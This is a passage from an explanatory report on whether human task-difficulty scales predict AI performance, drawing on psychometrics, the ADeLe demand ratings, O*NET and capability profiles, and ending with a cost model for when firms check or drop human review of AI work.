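The MIT study mostly compares different models on a scenario, so it can't show how consistently any one model succeeds. Success in its data rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. That could mean every task became slightly more reliable, or that each year about one task in ten went from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues infer that a rising tide makes individual workers less likely to be blindsided. This is true for someone whose job contains many varied tasks, but a worker who spends most of the day on one task could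 still see AI become reliable at it between one model and the next.

AI success can also rise quickly across a whole group of tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If the score is treated as a success rate, the rise to 70.3% is a gain of at least 5.5 in log-odds within eight months. A gain that large would have taken 13 years at the pace of the MIT study.

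This is the clearest case of a crashing wave, but new benchmarks are more likely than ordinary work to produce one. METR acknowledges that benchmark developers, including METR, mostly choose tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. These tasks are similar in difficulty, so a model that improves enough to do some of them can soon do many. Companies can also train models on any kind of task that a computer can grade.

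Progress has been less impressive on work that calls for judgment. For one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee.

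## What must hold for a human difficulty scale to fit a machine?

METR and Mertens et al. both ranked tasks by how long they take people, then measured how well AI systems did them. Such a ranking can forecast AI performance only if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the machine, and by a similar amount. Psychologists have long had to ask whether a test that works in one group of people also works in another, and their methods let us state these conditions fairly precisely.

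### What human difficulty scales rest on

A norm-referenced scale sets a task's level by the share of people who succeed. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, work with scales of this kind. In the simplest version, the level is:

level = −log₁₀(share of the world's population that succeeds)

A question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it and at level 2 if one in a hundred can. The level therefore depends on which people are counted. If half of a sample of graduate students solve a puzzle but only 5% of all people would, its level is 0.3 for the students and 1.3 for everyone. Since no test samples the whole world, Romero and colleagues had language models estimate worldwide success rates from the results of school and reasoning tests. They could check the method only by predicting the results of a test's full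 sample from those of a subgroup.

A criterion-referenced scale defines each level by what the task demands. For example, a tester can score short-term memory as the number of two-digit numbers someone remembers. A score of eight means the same thing for every test taker, but the tester can't say whether it is harder to reach than a given level on a planning scale without a link between the two scales. The usual link is how many people reach each level. Human norms can also enter through the descriptions of the levels. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 for 18 capabilities. Prunty and colleagues wrote level 1 with most adults in mind and level 5 with a small minority, though they don't claim that the levels match fixed shares of the population.

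The ability levels in O\*NET come from analysts' judgment, not from measurements of workers' performance. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, explain that eight trained analysts read about each occupation and rate the abilities it needs. O\*NET's *Level Scale Anchors* give them examples for different levels. For written comprehension, understanding highway signs is at 2, an apartment lease at 4, and an instruction book on repairing AI systems at 6. The analysts agree almost perfectly on which abilities each occupation needs most, but for 58 of the 78 occupations in the latest round they had earlier average ratings to consult. Their agreement also concerns what is hard for people. A program that reads only typed text might explain the lease but be unable to read a highway sign, because it has no camera.

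Exam difficulties and completion times both come from the performance of particular people. An exam question's difficulty reflects who sat the exam and what their teachers had covered. METR's times come from professionals who were new to each project and much slower than the staff who maintained the code. Timing the maintainers instead would shorten the times and could also change the order of the tasks, because familiarity probably speeds up some tasks more than others, especially those where a newcomer has to search through unfamiliar code.

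### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test takers with the same ability have the same chance of each answer, whichever group they belong to. *Position* gives the formal definition, which dates from 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the ability, g is the group and F is the probability distribution of the answers. Once we know someone's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict how they will answer. Each question's response curve therefore has the same slope and difficulty in both groups. The groups can still differ in their average scores, as long as ability accounts for the difference.

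Psychologists call a violation of this rule differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics question in convoluted English is harder for people still learning English than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. To measure it, researchers estimate the question's difficulty separately in each group, put the estimates on a common scale and subtract one from the other. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compared men with other students in this way and found no question with a meaningful difference.

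Take two tasks with a difficulty of 1 for people, so a person with an ability of 1 succeeds at each half the time. For an AI system that also has an ability of 1, the difficulties are −1 and 3. With a slope of 2, the system succeeds 98% of the time on the first task and 2% on the second, while the human scale predicts 50% for both. By a common convention in testing, differential functioning is large if it doubles the odds of success. Here it multiplies the odds by about 55 on the first task and divides them by about 55 on the second.

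The system's average over the two tasks is still 50%, as the human scale predicts, so the problem doesn't show in its total score. *Position* describes a similar problem in personality testing. A model that picks the same option for every statement can score close to the human average, because the test scores some statements in reverse.

*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) proposed testing for differential functioning between people and AI, and a chemistry test now provides a real case. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave 22 multiple-choice questions to 931 high school students and six chatbots. The students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. Several pairs of questions were equally hard for the students but not for the chatbots:

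| Questions | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 92% and 92% | 48% and 100% |
| 13 and 14 | 82% and 83% | 98% and 46% |
| 17 and 18 | 48% and 49% | 98% and 69% |
| 21 and 22 | 67% and 66% | 60% and 24% |

Across all 22 questions, the students' success rates are practically uncorrelated with the chatbots' (about −.07). Zeinfeld and colleagues used a regression to compare chatbots with students who had the same score on the rest of the test, and found differential functioning in ten questions. To check how often chance would produce such results, they repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots. The false alarms were concentrated in three questions that hardly separated strong students from weak ones, and only one of those three was among the ten. On every question that both the regression and a second statistical method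 flagged, the two disagree about which group the question favors. The second method's sign appears to be reversed, since the raw success rates agree with the regression.

Two chemistry specialists tried to explain why some questions favoured the chatbots and others did not. They noted that the chatbots avoided common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions, but struggled with diagrams that leave out the water molecules. The specialists knew beforehand which questions favoured the chatbots, so some of their explanation may be hindsight. The sample is also small, because the 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots, which each took the test 20 times. Three of the six were older versions that did much worse than the newer three.

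Matching chatbots with students by score raises a harder problem, because it relies on most questions working the same way for both. Most comparisons between groups of people meet this condition, so those questions can serve as a common measure. If nearly half the questions work differently, a student and a chatbot with the same score may have little in common beyond the number of right answers.

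### Why one scale works among people

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Suppose half of all people can do a certain verbal task and half can do a certain spatial task. If the two abilities were unrelated, someone who can do the verbal task would have a 50% chance of being able to do the spatial one. If the abilities correlate at .5, the chance is 67%. A single scale therefore predicts people's results on many tasks reasonably well, though far from perfectly. AI models' scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which is why Ho and colleagues could put them on one scale. But the abilities behind this pattern in models may not be the same as those behind it in people.

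People also share many abilities that hardly anyone thinks to test. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers look for what sets candidates apart and assume that every adult can perceive, reason and communicate at a basic level. They add that O\*NET's list of skills also focuses on what distinguishes adults from one another.

O\*NET's separate list of 52 abilities is a partial exception, as it includes memorization, near vision and speech recognition. In the last ten rounds of ratings, which covered 965 occupations including repeats, analysts never judged any of these three irrelevant to an occupation, but they judged peripheral vision irrelevant to well over half. The list omits some abilities, such as knowing that a plate is still on the table after someone covers it with a menu. Prunty and colleagues include this among their 18 capabilities as "object permanence".

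An ability that everyone has in abundance is invisible in data on people, even if the work is impossible without it. A formula from Prunty and colleagues makes this clear. For each ability that a task calls on, they take the margin, meaning the system's level minus the level the task demands. Leaving out a constant, they combine the margins like this:

log-odds of success = −ln(average of exp(−margin))

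The success rate depends mostly on the lowest margin. Suppose a waiter who has to read a handwritten order and work out the bill has a margin of 1 in reasoning and 6 in reading handwriting. The formula gives a success rate of 84%. One more unit of reasoning raises it to 94%, while one more unit of reading handwriting leaves it at 84%. A psychologist who studied a hundred such waiters would conclude that only reasoning matters for the task. But an AI system with a margin of 3 in reasoning and −3 in reading handwriting would succeed 9% of the time, and another unit of reasoning would make no visible difference.

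Prunty and colleagues chose this rule partly because it let them recover the known abilities of simulated systems, but they haven't shown that real tasks follow it. In some tasks, one ability can substitute for another, or a person can supply the missing one. For example, a waiter could type in the order and leave only the arithmetic to the machine.

### From curves across people to AI systems

The curves in personnel research come from people who had already been selected by an employer, army or college and had then learned the work. The tank gunners in Graham's lowest aptitude band hit more than half their targets, but they could all see the screen and had been through training. No minimum appeared among them, but one might still apply to a system that lacks something every gunner had.

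Ability also affects job performance differently in people than in machines. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) summarizes established models in which job performance depends directly on factual knowledge, practical skill and motivation. Part of an able worker's advantage probably comes from learning the job faster. A language model acquires most of its knowledge before it is given the job, and it has no career to motivate it. A validity coefficient of .3 combines all these influences, so it can't serve as the slope for a machine. Putka and colleagues found that 16 of 19 core studies of AI's impact on work used O\*NET data, but that the field has borrowed very little from research on how to analyze jobs or what job performance consists of.

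It is also unclear what counts as one worker. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* asked whether an updated model is still the "same person". Personnel curves compare different people, but a forecast of automation concerns successive versions of a system, and an update can change some abilities far more than others. The six models Prunty and colleagues profiled differed relatively little in knowledge and language, but on planning Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37.

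Comparisons between a single model's abilities are less reliable. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a given level means the same thing for different abilities. The six models' average scores look extremely uneven, at 5.6 for factual knowledge and 0.3 for object permanence, but the models got 46% of the questions involving object permanence right, compared with 59% for factual knowledge. Researchers would need people's results on the same questions to tell how much this profile differs from a human one. They could avoid human norms by building the scale on AI models' results, but Romero and colleagues object that this reference point would shift with every generation of models.

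Some findings about people do apply to machines. If output keeps rising among above-average workers, the work leaves room for better results than the average worker's, and there is no reason to expect a machine's progress to stall at the human average. Its progress may still follow a different curve, and data on people can't show what happens beyond the best of them. The arithmetic of thresholds also applies, as long as difficulty is measured for the machine. If a restaurant server's tasks vary widely in difficulty for people but are about equally hard for an AI system, the system's job curve will rise abruptly, while the servers' curve rises smoothly.

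A test score doesn't have its usual meaning when a machine takes the test. A student who gets 76% on the chemistry test can probably answer question 14, which 83% of all the students got right, but a chatbot with the same score may well get it wrong. For the same reason, a model that scores at the 90th percentile on a professional exam won't necessarily work like a professional at that percentile. The exam tests skills that vary among candidates, and the model may lack one that all the candidates have.

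### The case that difficulty belongs to the task

Prunty and colleagues argue for measuring what a task demands because these demands are properties of the work, whoever does it, just as a high-jump bar set at two metres is at two metres for everyone. Adding two eight-digit numbers, for example, takes more steps than adding two two-digit numbers, for a child or a computer. If difficulty is a property of the task in this way, people and machines should tend to fail on the same tasks. Romero and colleagues think they do, given a good measure of difficulty, although *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of only about .34 between human ratings of mathematics problems and their difficulty for language models.

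The argument is convincing for tasks that differ in one demand but much weaker for tasks that differ in kind. Deciding whether an eight-digit addition is harder than reading a smudged receipt requires some way to weigh arithmetic against eyesight. A human scale weighs them by how hard people find each, and people find the receipt easy and the addition tedious. The weighting would be very different for a pocket calculator, which adds easily but cannot read a receipt.

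A scale that describes demands could avoid this by keeping each demand separate, but that requires measuring them all. Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate how much about 19,500 benchmark questions demand of 18 capabilities. The raters agreed so poorly on two capabilities, including remembering to do something later, that the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that are demanding in one way tend to be demanding in others.

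No collections of tasks were available to rate for real jobs, so employees were asked to choose the five capabilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and divide 100 points among those five. The 410 usable responses show how important each capability is, but not what level of it the work requires. An employee who has never had trouble reading a colleague's handwriting may not choose eyesight as one of the five.

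Averaging can also hide a missing ability. Putka and colleagues describe an index proposed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that measures the gap between what AI can do and what an occupation requires of people for each capability, then averages those gaps, weighted by importance. With nine equally weighted capabilities, a system that met eight of the requirements and fell three levels short on the ninth would have an average gap of a third of a level, but it might be unable to do the job at all.

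## Are tasks that are hard for people also hard for AI?

A human difficulty scale could predict which tasks are harder for an AI system, how often it succeeds at each, and where it fails unexpectedly. A scale can get the order right but the success rates badly wrong. Suppose 90% of people succeed at the easiest of ten tasks and 10% at the hardest, while an AI system succeeds 99% of the time at the easiest and 80% at the hardest. Human difficulty could still correctly predict which tasks are harder for the system, but using the human success rate as a forecast would underestimate the system's success on the hardest task by 70 percentage points.

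### Harder questions of the same kind

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as shortening the keynote talks in a conference schedule.

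For most of these tasks, the researchers chose a measurable feature that matches what people consider hard, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then surveyed people, mostly non-experts, and used the answers to convert each feature into the percentage of people the participants would expect to fail. On this scale, the anagram "efe" (fee) scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50, and a jumble of "acknowledgements" scores 97. These scores reflect expectations, which may differ from how people actually perform.

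Every model was less accurate on questions that people were expected to find harder. The correlation was high for all five kinds of question, except that the BLOOM family of models showed no such pattern on addition problems. People's sense of difficulty can therefore be used to roughly rank questions by how hard they are for AI, at least within one kind of question.

Human difficulty is a less reliable guide to AI difficulty across different kinds of task. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, while GPT models still got some of the simplest anagrams wrong. Tasks with the same human difficulty rating can therefore have very different AI success rates. On the chemistry test, too, chatbots did better on some questions than on others that students found equally hard.

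The range of difficulty also matters. The sums ranged from one digit to 100 digits, so some were bound to be harder than others for almost any system. Questions in a school exam are all meant for the same students and differ mostly in subject matter, so small differences between people and machines can reverse their order of difficulty.

Estimating an AI system's success rate from human difficulty ratings also requires results from that system, because an anagram's rating, for example, stays the same while each generation of models gets better at anagrams.

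### Errors on easy questions

If human difficulty were the right scale and each question had a fairly sharp threshold, errors would quickly disappear as questions got easier. On a response curve with a slope of 3, a model fails 5% of the time at questions one unit below its ability, and only 0.2% of the time at questions two units below. Zhou and colleagues found nothing like this in most of their data. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Many of the remaining errors must have been caused by something that human difficulty doesn't measure.

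The wording of a question can make it harder for AI without making it much harder for people. The researchers describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", even though they answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly. A person who could add 50-digit numbers would hardly be confused by either wording. The researchers tested this sensitivity by wording each question in 15 different ways. Newer models were less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained even on easy questions.

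A model could give fewer wrong answers by declining questions it is likely to get wrong. Early models often gave no usable answer. Later models answered almost everything, replacing many of those non-answers with wrong answers. Models did not generally decline more often as questions got harder. In a second survey, people judging whether models' answers were correct accepted many wrong ones, except on easy sums and many anagrams, which are simple to check.

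These models are now old, and none used long chains of reasoning or outside tools. In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such errors still happened, but not how often. METR's 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 are better evidence that the problem persisted in later models, because Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person a few minutes or less.

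How other AI systems perform may predict these failures better than how hard people find the tasks. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that five models answered nearly all its multiple-choice questions correctly, and that different families of models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest ones. The errors were concentrated in questions about science that is still changing and questions that require updating a probability given new evidence. The models may share these errors because their training data overlapped, but the study couldn't establish the cause. If models share errors this widely, then when one gets a question wrong, another probably will too, however hard or easy the question is for people.

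### Rating questions on 18 demands

A single difficulty score combines all of a task's requirements according to how hard people find them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate the requirements separately in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates each question on 18 scales that start at 0, for no demand, and currently end at "5 or above". Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how long the task takes and how unusual it is. A separate score records how hard it is to guess the answer.

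In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use a well-known psychological test as an example. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for the marble? This question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, using a written description of each level and three example questions per level. Five people rated a sample of the questions, and agreement among them averaged .83 on an index where .70 usually counts as good. The five then settled on a joint rating, and GPT-4o's agreement with it averaged .86. GPT-4o can therefore use the scales much as people do, but this doesn't show that the ratings capture what makes a question hard for AI.

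A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it would succeed half the time. To keep other demands from distorting the result, the researchers counted only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science, based on about 3,800 questions.

These profiles can explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. Its ability level was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while several demands on OlymMATH Hard are around 4 and some reach 5.

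But those profiles alone would not have predicted a score as low as 13.3%, since an ability of 4.5 implies better-than-even odds on a question at level 4. The score was probably so low because several demands were close to the model's limit at once. Comparing one ability with one demand at a time doesn't capture this.

Some of the response curves are much steeper than others. On the scale for attention, which covers finding particular details in a stream of information, models mostly succeeded at levels 1 and 2 and failed at level 5. Success fell far more gradually as questions required more social science knowledge. Estimates above level 5 are less reliable because the benchmarks contain very few good questions that hard. The researchers also forced every curve toward zero success at level 20 and gave that invented point half the total weight in the fit.

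### How well do the demands predict success?

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a model would succeed on new questions, using the demands of each question and that model's results. To test the predictions, they measured how often a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would rank the two correctly 50% of the time.

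| Questions to predict | Right question ranked higher | Average error in predicted success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 percentage point |
| New tasks | 81% | 2 percentage points |
| New benchmarks | 75% | 4 percentage points |

The errors in the last column come from grouping questions with similar predictions and comparing the predicted and actual success rates in each group. An error of 4 points is small, but forecasts for individual benchmarks could be less accurate.

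A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did as well as the random forest on familiar tasks. It was less accurate on new tasks, at 79%, and the gap was wider on new benchmarks. Predictions based on what a question demands therefore seem to transfer better to unfamiliar work than predictions based on its wording alone. According to the 2025 preprint, training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each AI model, while the random forest took 4 seconds on a laptop chip.

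Accuracy on new benchmarks matters most for automation, since employers usually want to know about work unlike anything in the tests. The drop from 84% to 75% came mainly from reasoning models, whose figures fell by 5 to 11 points, compared with 1 to 6 for other models. This is worrying for forecasts about current systems, most of which reason at length.

These results are strong evidence that a task's demands matter, but much weaker evidence that *human* difficulty predicts AI success. The random forest learned how much weight to give each demand from each AI model's own successes and failures. It could therefore learn that a model handled advanced chemistry easily but struggled to follow a simple route on a map, even though most people find the chemistry harder. It also used the guessing score and the rating of how unusual a question is, which partly reflects whether a model has seen something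 similar in training. So a scale written in human terms can predict AI success rates quite well once it is fitted to the AI system.

Keeping demands separate also helps explain surprising failures. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its ratings suggest that it mainly tests whether a model can find the right details in the information it receives. A hospital that saw a model fail this benchmark might wrongly blame the model's medical knowledge. All 20 benchmarks either failed to cover the abilities they were meant to test, demanded other abilities, or did both.

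### Converting levels into shares of humanity

As a rule of thumb, each step up in ADeLe level divides the share of people who would succeed by ten. Romero and colleagues checked this rule by estimating a separate factor, or base, for each scale. With a base of 2, for example, moving up one level would only halve the share.

The researchers took questions with known human success rates from five sources: the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public ICAR reasoning tests, the UK Biobank health study's reasoning test, and 401 questions from the 2024 study of sums, anagrams and cities. A language model rated the demands of each question, and language models then estimated what share of the world's population would answer it correctly. For each scale, the researchers took the questions on which that demand was highest and drew a line relating its level to the estimated success rate.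 Cubing each base gives the last column of this table.

| Scale | Estimated base | Fall in human success from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32.0 | about 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17.2 | about 5,100-fold |
| Metacognition (such as judging what one knows) | 6.7 | about 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130-fold |
| Forming concepts and abstractions | 3.2 | about 32-fold |
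| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 3.0 | about 27-fold |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | about 5-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 4-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2-fold |

If these figures are even roughly right, an AI system that rises from level 1 to level 4 in spatial reasoning passes few people, while the same rise in attention takes it past nearly everyone. On the scale for understanding other minds, estimated success rose with the level, which Romero and colleagues attribute to too few examples. The line for atypicality explains only 12% of the variation in average difficulty between levels.

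The researchers sometimes interpret a high base to mean that AI errors increase quickly, but they calculate the base from estimated success rates for people. A base of 17 for attention therefore doesn't measure how fast AI performance declines.

### Can a language model stand in for missing people?

The bases are only as accurate as the language models' estimates of worldwide success. To check the models, Romero and colleagues gave them one group's results on a test question and had them estimate the results for everyone who took the test.

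This worked well for the ICAR reasoning tests. The estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, whereas using the group's own success rate gave an error of about 7 points. On PISA, the estimates were off by 9 to 11 points.

On TIMSS, the language models added little or nothing. Their average errors ranged from 12 to 16 points, while using one country's success rates as the forecast for all countries gave an error of 13. The unadjusted rates also ranked the questions better, with an average correlation of .83 between one country's results and the overall results. The models' estimates correlated with actual results at about .59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but at .02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia.

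Estimating worldwide success requires much more extrapolation. The test takers in the validation belonged to the group whose results the models had to predict, and most were students. The world's population includes babies, people with dementia and adults who never went to school. On the UK Biobank questions, one language model's worldwide estimates differed from the British participants' results by an average of 18 points, and another's by 41. Some difference is expected because the British participants aren't typical of humanity, but the two models' estimates must also have differed from each other by at least 23 points on average.

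The top of each scale is probably the least certain. School tests seldom include questions that fewer than one student in a hundred can answer, so they provide little direct evidence about abilities that one person in ten thousand has. The scales may also be circular. If a language model's guesses about what people find hard partly reflect what is hard for language models, the scales will make people and AI look more alike than they are.

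Romero and colleagues report that, on the adjusted scales, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other dimensions, but they give no table of AI systems' adjusted levels. Their fitted lines give some support to the comparison with reasoning. They imply that about 50 times fewer people can answer a level-4 question that mainly demands knowledge than one that mainly demands quantitative or logical reasoning, so a system at level 4 in both would rank much higher among people in knowledge. But the same lines imply that success at level 4 is about 30 times rarer in attention than in knowledge. Whether AI ranks highest in knowledge therefore depends on the systems' levels on every scale, and on estimates that are shaky for several scales.

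### Uneven profiles

Comparing models gives better evidence that AI is unusually strong in knowledge. In the ADeLe data, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training models to reason step by step improved their logical and quantitative reasoning, their ability to pick out relevant information and, more surprisingly, their understanding of other minds. These gains appeared even in a model with only 7 billion parameters, although only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds.

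Developers can therefore improve a model's reasoning without adding much to its knowledge. A small model can reason well despite having little knowledge, and a large older model can have the opposite profile. Among people, the two usually go together, so a person's score in one helps predict their score in the other. That inference is much riskier for a model, and even more so whenever developers adopt a new training method.

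AI systems do share many strengths and weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues profiled three models from Google and three from OpenAI. All six had similar profiles, and performance varied much more between capabilities than between models. The models were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects out of sight. Together with the errors that different models share in medical genetics, this suggests that a difficulty scale built for AI would apply across systems, at least while developers build them in similar ways.

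The heights of these profiles are less certain than their shape. No test question reached level 5 on any of the eight combined capabilities, and few reached level 4, so the models' average level of 5.6 for factual knowledge depends on extending the curve beyond the difficulty of the questions. The tests were also mostly text, with little on images, long plans or tool use.

A product can make up for a weakness in the model it is built on. Prunty and colleagues note that software that monitors what is happening in the background can in effect track unseen objects for a model that can't do so itself. Well-designed tools can also make the available actions obvious. In a restaurant, a tablet that lists every unpaid dish would spare an AI waiter from remembering which plates had left the kitchen. An unexpected failure can therefore disappear without any change in the model, and neither a human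 scale nor a profile of the model alone would predict this.

### From profiles to jobs

To connect these profiles to work, Prunty and colleagues used their survey of employees, which covered six areas:

- warehouses and logistics
- manufacturing, maintenance and repair
- numerical work, data and programming
- administration and planning
- customer service, marketing and human resources
- hospitality, sales and client care

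Each employee chose the five most important activities in their role from a list of 18, such as problem solving, checking and building rapport. For each activity, the researchers averaged the points that employees had given to each capability and converted the averages into weights that add up to 1. They then calculated how suitable each AI system was for an activity:

log of suitability = sum of (weight × log of the system's capability)

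The profiles already give capabilities as logarithms, so this is a weighted average of a profile's levels. A high level in one capability can make up for a low level in another.

The formula leaves out how much of each capability an activity requires. Suppose an activity is weighted 60% for language, 30% for planning and 10% for keeping track of hidden objects. The six systems averaged 4.0, 2.0 and 0.3 on these capabilities, which gives a suitability score of 3.0. The score would be the same whether the worker had to remember one plate under a napkin or follow dozens of crates through a warehouse.

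The rule that Prunty and colleagues used to build the profiles does account for required levels. If the activity requires level 2 in language and level 1 in both planning and tracking hidden objects, the rule predicts success about 54% of the time, leaving out its constant term. If it requires level 3 in tracking hidden objects instead, predicted success drops to 16%, but the weights and the suitability score stay the same. The researchers accept this limitation and recommend using the scores to choose tasks for a trial, not to estimate the chance of success.

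The scores also do little to show which activities AI will be able to do first. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable of the six systems for all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little from one activity to another. For almost every activity, employees gave most of the weight to the same few capabilities: planning, knowledge of facts, holding information in mind, language and practical know-how. The main exceptions were social activities. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did comparatively well at building rapport because it scored well on written tests of language and social understanding, but those tests are weak evidence of whether it could win over an annoyed hotel guest.

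Asking employees for required levels would fix the formula but not the deeper problem that people can describe only what the work demands of them. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and practised routines, whereas AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. A profile based on programmers' accounts could therefore make AI seem poorly suited to work it already does well. Comparing the predictions with AI systems' performance in real workplaces would reveal such mistakes, but the researchers have not yet done this.

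## When does a firm hand a task to AI?

A firm deciding whether to give a task to AI needs to know how often the system succeeds, what it costs to find the failures, and how much damage an undetected failure does. Because finding failures costs money and missed ones do damage, a steady rise in the success rate can leave the firm's decision unchanged for years and then suddenly reverse it.

### Checking costs and error costs

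Suppose an accounting firm pays $100 to have an accountant prepare a simple tax return. An AI system can attempt the return for $2, and having the accountant check the result costs $30. An error that reaches the tax office costs $1,000 in penalties and lost business. Assume for now that the accountant never makes mistakes and that checking catches every failure, after which the accountant redoes the return for $100. If the AI system succeeds with probability p, the firm's average cost per return is:

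accountant alone = 100

AI with checking = 2 + 30 + 100(1 − p)

AI without checking = 2 + 1,000(1 − p)

Using AI and checking its work is cheaper than using the accountant when p is above 32%. The check costs $30 and saves $900 each time it catches a failure, so dropping it saves money only when fewer than one return in 30 is wrong, which means p is above about 97%.

As the AI's success rate rises from 32% to 97%, each extra percentage point saves $1 per return, and the total cost falls gradually from $100 to about $35. Nearly all of that is the accountant's work, which falls from $98 to $33. When the firm drops the check, the accountant's work on these returns goes from $33 to zero at once, but the total cost doesn't jump because both options cost the same at that point. Gradual improvement in AI can therefore cause a sudden change in employment.

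Firms could be checking AI's work for a long time. Going from 32% to 97% is a gain of 4.1 in log-odds. That would take about ten years at the pace Mertens and colleagues measured for the leading models, or two to four years at the pace of progress on METR's software tasks.

Both turning points depend on the costs:

| Cost of checking | Cost of an uncaught error | Checked AI beats the accountant above | Unchecked AI is cheapest above |
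|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $200 | 32% | 70% |
| $30 | $1,000 | 32% | 96.7% |
| $30 | $10,000 | 32% | 99.7% |
| $10 | $1,000 | 12% | 98.9% |
| $60 | $1,000 | 62% | 93.3% |
| $90 | $1,000 | never worth checking | 90.2% |

Costlier errors don't change when AI first becomes useful, but the firm keeps checking the AI's work for longer. Raising the cost of an error from $1,000 to $10,000 would add about six years of checking at the slower pace. If checking is cheaper, the firm starts using AI sooner and keeps people involved for longer. If checking costs almost as much as doing the work, the firm goes straight from the accountant to unchecked AI. The most abrupt replacements should therefore happen in work that takes nearly as long to check as to do.

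The assumption that checking catches every failure matters a great deal. If the accountant misses one failure in ten, AI with checking has to succeed 64% of the time, not 32%, before it beats the accountant. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found in their survey that people do miss errors.

The firm also has to estimate p. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates how many expert evaluations are enough to certify that an AI system's answers meet a quality standard. Part of that number grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the system beats the standard, so halving the margin quadruples that part. In the tax example, suppose the true failure rate is 2.3%, one percentage point below the highest rate the firm can accept. By a rough calculation, the firm would have to check about 600 returns to be reasonably sure that the system meets its standard.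 A large firm that already checks every return would do this within weeks, but a firm with 50 returns a year would need 12 years, and an update to the AI system might force it to start again.

Economists find similar cutoffs in more general models. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) argues that AI must be better than the worker at something before the worker adopts it, but that this isn't enough. The worker adopts AI if:

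capability × fit ≥ what the worker earns without AI

Fit is the cosine of the angle between what the AI system is good at producing and what is valuable to the worker. The system needs twice as much capability with a fit of 0.5 as with a perfect fit, and no amount of capability is enough if the fit is zero.

### Last-mile costs

The $2 attempt assumes that the AI system can already read the client's records and apply the firm's rules. Last-mile costs are the costs of fitting a general AI system to a particular workplace, such as connecting it to the firm's data, training it on the firm's cases and paying engineers to maintain it. These costs are often about the same whether the system handles a hundred returns or ten thousand.

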